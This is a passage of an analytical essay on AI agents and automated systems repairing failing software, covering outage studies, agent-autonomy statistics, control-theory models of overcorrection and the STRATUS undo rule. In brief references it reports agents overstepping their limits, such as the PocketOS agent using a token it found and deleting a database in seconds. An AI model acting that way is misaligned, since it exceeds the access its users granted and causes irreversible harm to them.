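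Data on how people use one of these tools can partly separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Fixing something broken was the main purpose of 26% of them, and operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, was the purpose of another 17%. If these 43% of sessions produced 65% of the reported failures and the other 57% produced 35%, a fixing or operating session was about two and a half times as likely as any other to lead to a report:

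(65 ÷ 43) ÷ (35 ÷ 57) ≈ 2.5

But the two sets don't match well. Operating software also includes monitoring it, many of the failures came before October 2025, and some involved other tools. Users may also be quicker to complain when an agent damages code that used to work. The ratio is weak evidence that repair is riskier than other work, though it is better evidence than the 65% alone.

Anthropic also examined sessions that hit trouble, such as an error, a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. Among users who seemed to be novices at the task, 60% of these sessions still succeeded at least partly, compared with about 80% for users rated intermediate or higher. Agents therefore often recover from trouble, especially when a competent person directs them. But Anthropic measured whether users got what they wanted, which doesn't distinguish failed sessions that left the code as it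 was from those that ruined it.

### How engineers ended incidents at Microsoft

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service. People, not AI agents, led the response. The researchers left out about 35% of the incidents because they had no complete post-mortem. Satarin (2023) presents the study's figures in a talk of the same name.

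| What ended the incident | Share of 152 incidents |
|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% |
| Change to infrastructure, such as adding capacity or moving traffic | 21.1% |
| Fix by an outside party | 15.8% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Ad-hoc fix | 11.8% |
| Code fix | 7.9% |
| Transient problem | 7.9% |

In nearly 80% of the incidents, service came back without a fix to code or configuration. This makes sense because engineers want to restore service quickly and can look for the cause afterwards. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026) explains that responders therefore undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. Some of these repairs must be wrong guesses, which is acceptable if a wrong guess does little harm.

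The study has no category for a wrong guess that made things worse. The shares add up to 100%, so each incident has one entry, presumably for whatever finally restored service. If engineers rolled back a release, lost an hour, and then corrected a setting, the incident would probably count as a configuration fix. In about 30% of the incidents, engineers knew the cause, but poor documentation, slow deployment or manual steps delayed them. For another 27.6%, the reason for any delay was unclear. If the RBS outage had been in this dataset, the study might not have recorded its disastrous rollback.

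Rollbacks also ended incidents faster than manual fixes to code or configuration. But engineers can roll back only when a recent change is the likely cause, and those incidents may be easier to fix. If the transient incidents cleared without a repair, about one serious incident in thirteen ended by itself, and engineers could have credited whatever repair they were trying at the time.

These numbers change easily in retelling. In *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a Microsoft summary of the study, Wang, Bansal and colleagues apply the 80% only to incidents that began with a code or configuration bug. Satarin subtracts the two kinds of fix from all incidents, so the 80% in that calculation must refer to all 152.

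### Outages in which recovery failed

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, looked at many more companies but had to rely on public information. For each of 32 internet services and each month from 2009 to 2015, they searched the web for outages and read the first 30 results. These 2,688 searches turned up 1,247 news stories and post-mortems about 597 outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage.

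The researchers wanted to know why services with so many spare parts still failed. They concluded that a spare helps only if software detects the fault, the failover works, and the spare itself works. In the outages they studied, failover sometimes failed to start the backup generators, switch to a backup network device, or move data to another data centre. Most of these failed repairs probably did no additional harm, since a generator that doesn't start leaves the outage as it was.

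Gunawi and colleagues describe "numerous" outages with a flaw somewhere in this chain, but failed recovery isn't among their 13 root causes, which include load, upgrades and human error. They recorded rollback only as a way of fixing an outage. A rollback that caused an outage could appear under upgrades, configuration or human error, depending on what the news stories emphasised.

*Failure Recovery* (Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, 2013) reviewed major outages of the preceding years, including those at AWS in 2011 and Azure in 2012, and concluded that recovery often amplifies and prolongs failures. In another of its cases, from September 2010, Facebook's software was supposed to replace any invalid setting in a cache with a fresh copy from a database. When the database's copy was invalid too, the software kept requesting it until the database was overwhelmed. Engineers corrected the setting,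 but the software treated each unanswered request as a sign of another invalid setting and sent a new request, and this loop continued until a complete shutdown.

In December 2010 a bug crashed about 20% of running copies of Skype, including at least a quarter of the "supernodes", the copies that helped others connect. The crashed copies restarted and all tried to connect through the remaining supernodes. Each overloaded supernode shut itself down to protect the user's computer it ran on, which left even more work for the rest.

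Guo and colleagues call harmful recovery "a common problem". They may be right, but they cite only eight outages, and they chose ones that were already famous. Their recommendation doesn't depend on how common the problem is. They argue that recovery should first do no harm, and that software should sometimes do nothing when it can't tell whether its action is making things worse. They don't recommend inaction in general, because ordinary failures would then go unrepaired.

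Random sampling avoids some of this selection. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examines a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Error-handling code is automatic repair on the smallest scale, and programmers rarely see it run. Simple tests of that code could have caught the underlying faults in 58% of the catastrophic failures. But incorrect handling includes ignoring an error as well as responding harmfully, and the sample excludes errors that the code handled correctly.

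### How often deployed agents stop and ask

Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users share control with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This is field evidence that agents sometimes stop to ask instead of continuing.

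Anthropic also sampled 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next) and grouped the agent's reasons for stopping. The most common reason, at 35%, was to let the user choose between approaches. In 12% of cases the agent asked for missing credentials or access, as the PocketOS agent could have done before using a token it had found. In 11% it wanted approval before acting. These are shares of the stops, so they don't show how often the agent asked before a dangerous action. Asking the user to choose between two designs is also much less than escalating a problem. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

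Users interrupted about 5% of turns when they were new and about 9% once they had experience. The share of sessions in which they let the agent act without any approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to more than 40%. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. This may work well for writing code, but it is a poor defence against a destructive repair. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so someone who saw the command as it ran would have been too late to prevent the damage.

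A separate sample contained 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This is reassuring about a single action but less so about a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

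They are probably spread unevenly, and many will be as ordinary as sending a customer an email. Deploying bug fixes and patches to production web applications, the work in the sample most like live repair, averaged 3.6 out of 10 for risk. That was among the higher averages, though some of the other high ones may have come from tests rather than real use.

Claude made all of these classifications, and privacy restrictions kept Anthropic from inspecting the underlying conversations. When the company checked Claude's judgements on other data, it found that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so 73% is probably too high. The figures also cover only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026, and none of them separates agents repairing a failing system from agents doing other work.

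### Network repair at Microsoft without a person

The one report on agents that do this, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), describes a system of agents that repairs the network behind Microsoft's Azure cloud. One agent receives the alert and decides whether the system may handle that kind of incident. A second writes a plan with conditions for abandoning it, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and starts a rollback if the network hasn't recovered.

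The system also has many of the limits that were missing in earlier outages. Before each action, it checks which customers the action could affect and whether other repairs are under way nearby. If the possible harm is too great, it blocks the action and escalates. It saves each device's configuration before changing it. When agents fail too often at one kind of incident, the system automatically reduces their authority over that kind.

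Malik, who works for Azure Networking, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories, and that repairs that took people hours now take minutes. The agents made unneeded repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and no customer noticed any of them. Malik also reports "zero critical incidents".

These are the best published results for autonomous repair of a live system, but Malik gives almost no absolute numbers. Zero critical incidents means little without the number of repairs. If a system makes *n* independent repairs with no critical incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. That limit is one critical incident per 100 repairs after 300 repairs, and one per 100,000 after 300,000. Azure's network is large, so the number of repairs may well be high, but Malik gives only a period of "multiple months".

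It is also unclear what Malik counted as a critical incident. Malik explains the zero by adding that no potentially harmful action reached the live network "without appropriate verification". That means the checks ran, but an action can pass its checks and still do harm, as Azure's own blast update did in 2012. The 5% covers repairs that weren't needed but not wrong repairs to real faults, so it isn't a false remediation rate, which would include every repair that failed or made the incident worse. Such a rate would presumably include the "small percentage" of attempts that the system rolled back.

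The comparison with people may also make the agents look better than they are. The agents handle familiar incidents and pass on the rest, so a fair test would compare them with engineers working on those same incidents. Malik doesn't explain how the human baseline was chosen. Still, the results support the narrow claim that agents can do well on familiar faults when nearly every action is reversible and strict limits apply.

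### The missing denominator

The rate of harmful repairs is the number of harmful repairs divided by the number of all repairs attempted. Most of these studies count only some of the harmful repairs and don't count how many repairs were attempted.

Uneven reporting can make harmful repairs look far more common than they are. Suppose agents make 10,000 repairs and 1% of them do harm. If people report half of the 100 harmful repairs but only one in a thousand of the 9,900 harmless ones, the public record contains 50 harmful repairs and about 10 harmless ones, so about 83% of reported repairs did harm. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the share in the public record would rise only to about 91%, a change few readers would notice.

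The totals depend just as much on who is counting. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 failures, and the study of agents acting on people's behalf used 695 incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker. None of these totals is an estimate of how much damage agents do. In the study by Gunawi and colleagues, one social network appeared to have 23 outages a year, far more than any other service, mostly because the company announced its outages in press releases. Ranking the services by public reports would therefore have put one of the most open companies last.

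Many companies are less open. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that cloud providers usually publish little or nothing about their failures and sometimes don't admit to an outage. Some people in the industry wanted mandatory reporting, but the institute thought it unlikely. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) contrasts cloud services with cars, which American government agencies evaluate for safety. Researchers can also compare the number of car crashes with the number of miles driven, but nobody publishes how many repairs are attempted in the world's data centres.

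Successful repairs are hard to count even inside a company, because good automatic recovery hides the fault. Guo and colleagues describe a Google cluster in which one copy of the software could never join the others because someone had misspelled its name in a configuration file. The cluster was designed to work with a copy missing, so it kept running, which hid the mistake. But it could now survive only one more failure instead of two. A simple count would include this as an averted outage, even though the cluster was left weaker than its owners believed.

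A good decision to stop leaves little evidence. If an agent decides not to restart a database and it recovers by itself, there is no outage to investigate and no repair to record, whereas if the agent restarts it and it recovers, the log shows a successful repair. A company that judges its agents by these logs will favour the ones that act.

Facebook's figures for its network-repair software show that a company can record every repair attempt, but they omit how many failed attempts did harm. Attempts and harm are both easier to record when an agent makes the repair, because software can log each action the agent takes or rejects and the state of the system before and after. Malik's system already records every decision and its outcome, so Microsoft could publish the number of repairs, failures, rollbacks and escalations for each kind of incident.

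## Why correcting under delay and noise can amplify an error

Better records would show how often repairs do harm, but not why a reasonable repair can do harm. Part of the explanation is mathematical. An agent can measure an error accurately, correct it in the right direction every time, and still make it grow. Three simple models, from quality control, control theory and the study of computer networks, show how.

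### Noise: Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming devised the funnel experiment to show what happens when people adjust a process without studying why its results vary, a habit he called "tampering". As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper and tries to get them to stop as close to a target as possible. The marbles roll a little after landing, so they miss even when the funnel is directly above the target.

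Moving the funnel after each marble by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction, can make the misses larger. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes this as one of four rules from Deming's 1986 book. Suppose four marbles roll 2 cm right, 2 cm left, 1 cm left and 3 cm right. If the funnel stays where it is, they stop at 2, −2, −1 and 3. If the funnel is moved to cancel each miss, they stop at 2, −4, 1 and 4, because the funnel moves to −2 after the first miss, the second marble rolls another 2 cm left from there, and so on. The average squared miss rises from 4.5 to 9.25.

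The general result assumes that the rolls average zero, are independent, and have the same variance, σ². If eₙ is the nth roll, a full correction for the previous roll puts the funnel at −eₙ₋₁. This comes too late to change the previous roll and is added to the next one, so the next marble stops at eₙ − eₙ₋₁. The variances of independent quantities add even when one is subtracted from the other, so the variance of the misses is 2σ², twice the variance without corrections.

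A gentler correction does less harm. If the person moves the funnel by only a fraction k of each miss, its position f changes like this:

fₙ₊₁ = fₙ − k(fₙ + eₙ) = (1 − k)fₙ − keₙ

After many marbles, the variance of the funnel's position settles at a value F that satisfies F = (1 − k)²F + k²σ², which gives F = kσ²/(2 − k). Each marble then adds its own roll:

variance of the misses = σ² + kσ²/(2 − k) = 2σ²/(2 − k)

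The variance stays the same only with no correction (k = 0). A one-tenth correction raises it by about 5%, a half correction raises it by a third, and full correction (k = 1) doubles it.

Deming's other two rules ignore where the funnel was before. Under the first, the person sets the funnel as far from the target as the last marble stopped, but on the opposite side. Under the second, the person sets it over the spot where the last marble stopped. In Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, the first rule produces a system that "explodes" and the second produces one that drifts ever further from the target. Under both rules, the variance grows by σ² with every marble.

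Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that these conditions are uncommon in industries such as oil refining, where processes run continuously and active control has worked very well for decades. In the experiment, the funnel starts in the right place, so there is nothing to correct. If the funnel is knocked 10 cm off target and σ is 2 cm, leaving it alone gives an average squared miss of 10² + 2² = 104, while full correction soon brings this down to 8. In general, full correction beats leaving the funnel alone whenever the lasting error is larger than σ. Watching four marbles and then moving the funnel once to cancel their average miss works even better, giving 4 + 4/4 = 5, though those four marbles land far from the target.

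In a serious incident, the lasting error is usually much larger than the noise, so the funnel experiment is a poor argument against repairing a service that is failing half its requests. It applies better to small alarms and to the period after a repair, when an agent may keep adjusting a healthy system because its measurements still vary from minute to minute.

### Delay: correcting an error that has already gone

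Now suppose there is no noise, but the agent's dashboard is two minutes behind. The service has had 10% too little capacity for some time. Every minute, the agent adds as much capacity as the dashboard shows to be missing, or removes any surplus it shows. The agent's changes take effect within a minute, and nothing else affects the service.

| Minute | Actual shortage (%) | Shortage on the dashboard (%) | Actual shortage if the agent corrects only a quarter (%) |
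|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | −10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | −20 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −20 | −10 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −10 | −20 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 10 | −20 | −1.3 |
| 7 | 30 | −10 | −1.4 |
| 8 | 40 | 10 | −1.3 |

The agent's first action fixes the shortage, but the dashboard still shows a shortage of 10% for the next two minutes, so the agent adds the same capacity twice more and creates a surplus of 20%. Because of the same delay, it then removes capacity for too long. By minute 8 the shortage is four times the original, and at minute 12 there is a surplus of 70%. An agent that corrects only a quarter of the error it sees on the dashboard comes within 1% of the right capacity by minute 4 and stays within 1.5% after that.

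If x is the error and the agent subtracts a fraction k of the error from d steps ago, then:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − kxₙ₋d

The error dies away only if k is above zero and below 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two, and about 0.15 with ten. In *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (which uses k for the delay), Matsunaga (1999) credits this result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and extends it to two errors that affect each other.

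At the limit, a swing neither grows nor shrinks. It can be pictured as a point moving around a circle of radius 1, turning through an angle ω at each step. The correction moves the point from one position to the next, so its length k must equal the straight-line distance between them, 2 sin(ω/2). The correction must also be opposite in direction to the point's position d steps ago, which first happens when ω = π/(2d + 1). Putting this angle into 2 sin(ω/2) gives the limit on k. A full swing at the limit takes 4d + 2 steps, or ten steps when the delay is two.

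The same equation appears in neural network training when a program updates a network using calculations based on an older version of it. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulated this with a correction of 0.2 and random noise. With a delay of ten steps, where the formula puts the limit at 0.15, the error quickly grew out of control. The paper also reports training a simple model on real data, where the largest safe correction shrank in proportion as the delay grew. These results show that the formula works outside the simple case for which mathematicians proved it, though they concern training rather than repair.

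A correction that is safe in normal operation can become unsafe during an incident, because monitoring often slows down when a system is in trouble. Knight Capital's monitoring tool, for example, fell behind during heavy trading. An agent that corrects half of each error is stable with a two-step delay. With a three-step delay, the largest fraction it can correct while remaining stable falls to about 0.45, so correcting half makes the error grow.

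### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure, or self-sustaining overload, can happen even if everyone has perfect information. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave engineers a common framework for failures previously known by names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it exaggerated how new the idea was, since control engineers and health-care researchers already knew such problems well.

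Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and users send 280. Each user's program waits a few seconds for an answer and, if none comes, sends the request once more. The database works through its queue in order and cannot detect that a program has stopped waiting.

A backup job slows the database for a minute, and the queue becomes so long that every answer arrives too late. Each of the 280 requests a second fails and is retried once, so the database now receives 560 a second. When the backup job ends, the database can again handle 300 a second, but the queue keeps growing. Because each request arrives twice, demand must fall below 150 requests a second before the queue can shrink, even though the service ran comfortably at 280 before the backup.

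Wasted work keeps the overload going. If the database rejected requests it had no room for and answered the other 300 in time, fewer programs would retry. The load would fall from 560 to about 410 in the next round of retries, then to 355, 323, 300 and finally 280.

An agent can easily misjudge a repair in this situation. If it finds and stops the backup job, it has removed the original cause, but the failures continue, so it may decide that its diagnosis was wrong and start changing something else. Or it may turn away a third of the users, which leaves 187 requests a second, or 373 with retries. That is still too many for the service to improve. If the agent then lets the users back in, it abandons the right repair because the cut was too small. The agent needs one large cut here, although small corrections work well when information is delayed. Restarting the database also works because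 it discards the queue, as long as the waiting programs don't all return at once. AWS's engineers cleared their lease backlog in 2025 by limiting requests and restarting machines.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule for how much demand a system can safely take. The limit is its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which its own reactions can multiply the load or reduce the capacity. If normal demand is below this limit, the system will recover once the cause has gone. In the example, the limit is 300 ÷ 2 = 150. With two retries per request it would be 100, and with unlimited retries no level of demand would be safe. Few companies could afford to run so far below capacity, so they accept some risk.

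### Finding metastable failures in real outages

To find out how common these failures are, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports. They looked for a temporary trigger, a process that multiplied the work, and repairs typical of overload, such as turning requests away. Their main test was whether something kept the system failing after the trigger was gone. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers used judgement and marked some cases as only plausible.

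The researchers found 21 such failures and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. These included the AWS storage outage of April 2011 and at least three more of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers turned away or reduced load in over 55%. The 55% figure partly reflects how the researchers searched, because they had treated this kind of repair as a sign of a metastable failure.

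The Twitter case shows how far load may have to fall. During a test at peak load, requests began to queue and filled the memory of the service's machines. The machines then spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, so the queue grew. Engineers reduced the load to more than 20% below a level the service had handled without trouble earlier in the test, but the share of successful requests kept falling. It stayed below target until they restarted the service.

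Huang and colleagues also deliberately caused metastable failures in a small database with three copies. They sent it about 6,200 requests a second, with up to four retries each, and temporarily cut the main server's processing power. The database recovered after losing 78% of that power for ten seconds. After losing 80% for ten seconds, it was still failing when the experiment ended several minutes later, with successful requests down by about 90%. It recovered when the researchers restored the power one second sooner or sent 30% fewer requests. The exact boundary will differ between systems, but in this one a one-second delay in the repair was enough to prevent recovery during the experiment.

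A permanent fix can make the next failure worse. After an outage in 2013, Spotify's engineers made their software log more detail about failed requests so they could understand the cause. In a later outage, the extra logging made every retry take more work and added to the overload. Huang and colleagues give a second example, from AWS. In 2014, storage servers had stopped retrying requests to an overloaded locking service, so engineers decided the servers should keep retrying, which could make a future overload worse. A different AWS service suffered a retry storm the next year, but Huang and colleagues don't show that the earlier decision caused it.

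*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. A repair agent could use such a model to estimate how much traffic to turn away, instead of finding out by trial and error on the live system.

### Taking over a process nobody has been following

When automation cannot handle a situation, a person often has to take over. Bainbridge (1983) explains why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on industrial plants. In several studies, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners made it swing around the target, as in the delay model. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine do the work may control the process like a beginner.

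Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the result. A bad reading may mean that the plant is still faulty or that the operator's last adjustment was too strong. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the fault was too large to control.

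An engineer who takes over from a repair agent would face the same difficulty, and some of the agent's actions might not have taken effect yet. In the table above, an engineer who arrives at minute 2 sees a 10% shortage on the dashboard, although there is already a surplus. The engineer would probably add more capacity unless they had a list of what the agent did and when, which would let them work out that the shortage had gone.

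Bainbridge's solution depends on how fast the process fails. If shutting it down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it. A person can take over if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to people who supervise AI agents. The comparison is reasonable, but software engineers rarely need the fine manual control that Bainbridge describes. The loss of practice in diagnosis and the lack of an up-to-date picture are more relevant to them.

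### Where the models fit an AI agent

A reasoning agent can do better than the agents in the funnel and delay models, which follow a fixed rule and act at every step. In the delay example, it could add 10% at minute 0 and then wait until minute 3, when the dashboard would show that the shortage had gone. Waiting for each result avoids the effect of the delay, so the agent can safely correct the whole error. It could also keep acting but subtract the corrections that had not yet appeared on the dashboard.

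Waiting works only if the agent knows how long the delay is. Google's AI Operator waits for a set period, and if a repair takes longer than that to show results, the agent may add another repair on top of one that is already working. Waiting can also allow too much damage, as with the database that needed rescuing a second sooner, so an agent has to weigh the value of more information against the damage done in the meantime.

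Waiting doesn't help when several agents correct the same error without coordinating. If two agents each correct a full 10% shortage, they create a 10% surplus, which they turn back into a 10% shortage on the next round. With three agents, the 10% shortage becomes a 20% surplus and then a 40% shortage, even with no delay. Microsoft's network-repair system avoids this by checking for other repairs nearby before it acts.

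The clearest real incidents of swinging involve ordinary software. In 2012, for example, a failover at GitHub moved a database's work to a second server and then back again. None of the AI agent cases described earlier clearly follows this pattern. The eight-hour debugging session is closer to Deming's rule of placing the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, because the agent kept starting from the broken code it had just written.

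The models also assume that the agent corrects in the right direction. After a wrong diagnosis, k may in effect be negative, and then every correction, however small, adds to the error, no matter how long the agent waits. Knight Capital's staff made this kind of mistake when they removed the working code.

Most of the destructive cases fit none of the models. The agent at PocketOS sent a single command, so there were no repeated corrections to go wrong. In the funnel and delay models, a later correction can cancel an earlier one, but no opposite correction can restore a deleted database. The GitLab engineer noticed the mistaken deletion about as fast as a person could, but nearly all the data was already gone.

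## What an undo mechanism can and cannot guarantee

Some researchers try to stop agents from taking actions they can't reverse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repairs cloud services under a rule called transactional no-regression. The rule is meant to ensure that the service never ends up measurably worse than the agents found it, however many repairs they try.

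### How the rule works

In STRATUS, the agents that detect and diagnose a fault can only read. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them. To judge a change, the system calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Before each attempt, the mitigation agent records the current state as a checkpoint. It then runs a plan of at most 20 commands. If the severity score is no higher than it was at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

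In one of the paper's examples, a service has a severity of 15. The agent shuts down the running copies, installs a faulty version and starts three copies again. Severity rises to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent reverses everything and severity returns to 15. A temporary rise is allowed, so when a sound upgrade takes severity from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, the agent keeps the upgrade.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, an undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and each attempt has a limited number of commands, so it always reaches the comparison. The proof is by induction:

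1. When the agents detect the failure, severity has some value b.
2. Suppose that severity is no higher than b at some later moment between attempts. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same.
3. If an agent makes an attempt and keeps the changes, severity is no higher than it was before the attempt, so it is still no higher than b.
4. If the undo agent reverses the attempt, the system returns to its earlier state, where severity was no higher than b.

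Severity is therefore never above b between attempts, however many the agents make. The proof says nothing about severity during an attempt.

### Whether undo helps an agent succeed

An undo also lets an agent start its next attempt from a clean state. On AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9 of 13 repair problems, and the next best agent solved 6. STRATUS solved 2 when limited to one attempt per problem and 3 when it could retry but not undo, so retrying helped little unless the agent could first undo its failed attempt.

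On ITBench, another set of simulated failures, it solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo. In eight of the problems, restarting the failing programs alone cleared the alert, so undo could add little.

The GPT-4o version in these tests dates from August 2024. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) later ran STRATUS with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the best result in the study, and the researchers credit its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, which lacks STRATUS's undo system, repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added brief, unrelated faults as noise, STRATUS's repair rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%.

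Clark and colleagues don't report results for STRATUS without undo, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of undo. It does suggest that a stronger model can often succeed without undo. But the guarantee is about how much damage unsuccessful repairs leave behind, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### What the severity score misses

The proof assumes that severity changes only when an agent changes something. In a real incident, the fault may get worse or clear by itself. Suppose a disk is filling up and severity would rise from 15 to 40 without a repair. A repair that holds it at 20 helps, but STRATUS would undo it because 20 is more than 15. If the fault were clearing by itself and severity would have fallen from 15 to 0, STRATUS would keep a harmful repair that left it at 10, because 10 is less than 15.

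Unrelated faults could cause the same mistake if they raise the score just as STRATUS checks a sound repair. This may partly explain why STRATUS did so much worse with noise, although Clark and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how long an attempt lasts. In the example with the faulty version, suppose severity stays at 24 for two minutes and at 30 for another two before the undo. The extra damage is (24 − 15) × 2 + (30 − 15) × 2 = 48 severity-minutes, as much as the original fault does in about three minutes. STRATUS allows nine retries, so there could be ten such failures, which together would add as much damage as about half an hour of the original fault. A repair can therefore be compounding even if its undo works perfectly. The limit of 20 commands doesn't prevent this, because a single command can take hours.

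The severity score doesn't capture some kinds of harm. An agent can delete old customer records or leak a password without raising an alert, breaking a service agreement or making a machine unhealthy. Other harm appears only after the scores have been compared. If an agent switches off nightly backups to relieve an overloaded database, severity may fall, so the change stays, and nobody may notice the harm until someone needs a backup months later.

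Chen and colleagues acknowledge that side effects may go unnoticed if they don't immediately trigger an alert. They argue that without transactional no-regression, nothing guarantees that anyone will find and reverse them. But their rule guarantees this only when an attempt also raises the severity score, so the side effects remain if the score stays the same or falls.

### Reversing an action exactly

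Chen and colleagues write that their software enforces exact undo, but they concede that perfect undo is still a practical challenge in systems as complex as clouds. STRATUS comes closer to it by rejecting commands that have no undo and replacing some destructive commands with reversible ones. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the tool moves it to a backup volume, so the undo agent can move it back.

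Moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it is a good precaution, but it has drawbacks. The file still takes up storage, so someone must eventually delete it for good. A program that needs the file will fail until it is restored. The agent must also be unable to empty the backup volume, or it can still destroy the data in two steps.

*POLAR* (2026), which proposes a different safeguard, objects that systems like STRATUS reverse the steps they have recorded, so people can inspect the recovery path only after the agent has acted. This objection is only partly fair, because STRATUS requires each command to have an undo before it runs. But having an undo for each command doesn't prove that running them all will restore the original state.

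*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for restoring a state exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is undoing the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that records every change may meet only the first requirement.

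The tests also show that an exact undo can still do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased anything another writer had added since the agent's edit. In a database test, removing a table that an agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that had been added to the table later. For files, a program that merged the versions could keep both sets of edits if they were in different paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved.

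STRATUS's rule of one writer at a time doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to its own agents. Customers keep placing orders while an agent works, and engineers or other automation may change the same machines. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lets several agents work at once by locking whatever they share and tracking which steps depend on one another. When a step fails, the system can undo or replan the steps that relied on it. This too covers only participants that use SAFEFLOW.

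### Going back without losing later work

In *Undo for Operators*, an older project that did not involve AI, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an e-mail server that let a human operator reverse a mistake, such as a badly configured spam filter, without losing the mail that had arrived since.

A program in front of the server recorded each user's request before the server could mishandle it. To undo a mistake, the operator rewound the whole server to an earlier time, made any repair, and replayed the recorded requests. The record held what users had asked for, not what the server had done, so the repaired server could handle the same requests correctly. For example, if a user had deleted a message after the mistake, the replay would delete it again.

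Replay can change things that users have already seen. A corrected spam filter might remove a message that someone read yesterday. The system put a note in the person's mailbox to explain the change. It also delayed final delivery-failure notices, typically by four hours, which gave the operator time to fix the server and deliver the message. The sender was told at once that delivery had failed and that the server would keep trying. Once the final notice had gone out, the system would not deliver the message during a replay, because the sender might already have done something else about it.

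Keeping this record cost little. Brown and Patterson estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. Recovery was slower. Rewinding the server took almost ten minutes, though they thought better storage software could reduce this to seconds. The system then replayed 8.8 requests a second, when up to 6.7 a second had originally arrived. Half an hour of traffic at that rate would take about 23 minutes to replay. If new requests kept arriving just as fast and also needed replaying, catching up would take more than an hour and a half:

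30 × 6.7 ÷ (8.8 − 6.7) ≈ 96 minutes

Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend messages already sent to the internet. They also postponed testing whether the system helped human operators.

### Offsetting what cannot be erased

When an effect has left the system, the best remaining option may be a compensating action, which offsets the effect without erasing it.

| What happened | Possible compensation | What remains |
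|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted data and no copy exists | Rebuild them from other records | Whatever the other records lack |
| It sent a wrong message | Send a correction | People may have acted on the first message |
| It made a payment | Request a refund | Fees, delay, and the risk of a refusal |
| It leaked a password | Replace the password | Anything an outsider did with it first |
| It leaked medical records | Warn the patients | The records are no longer private |

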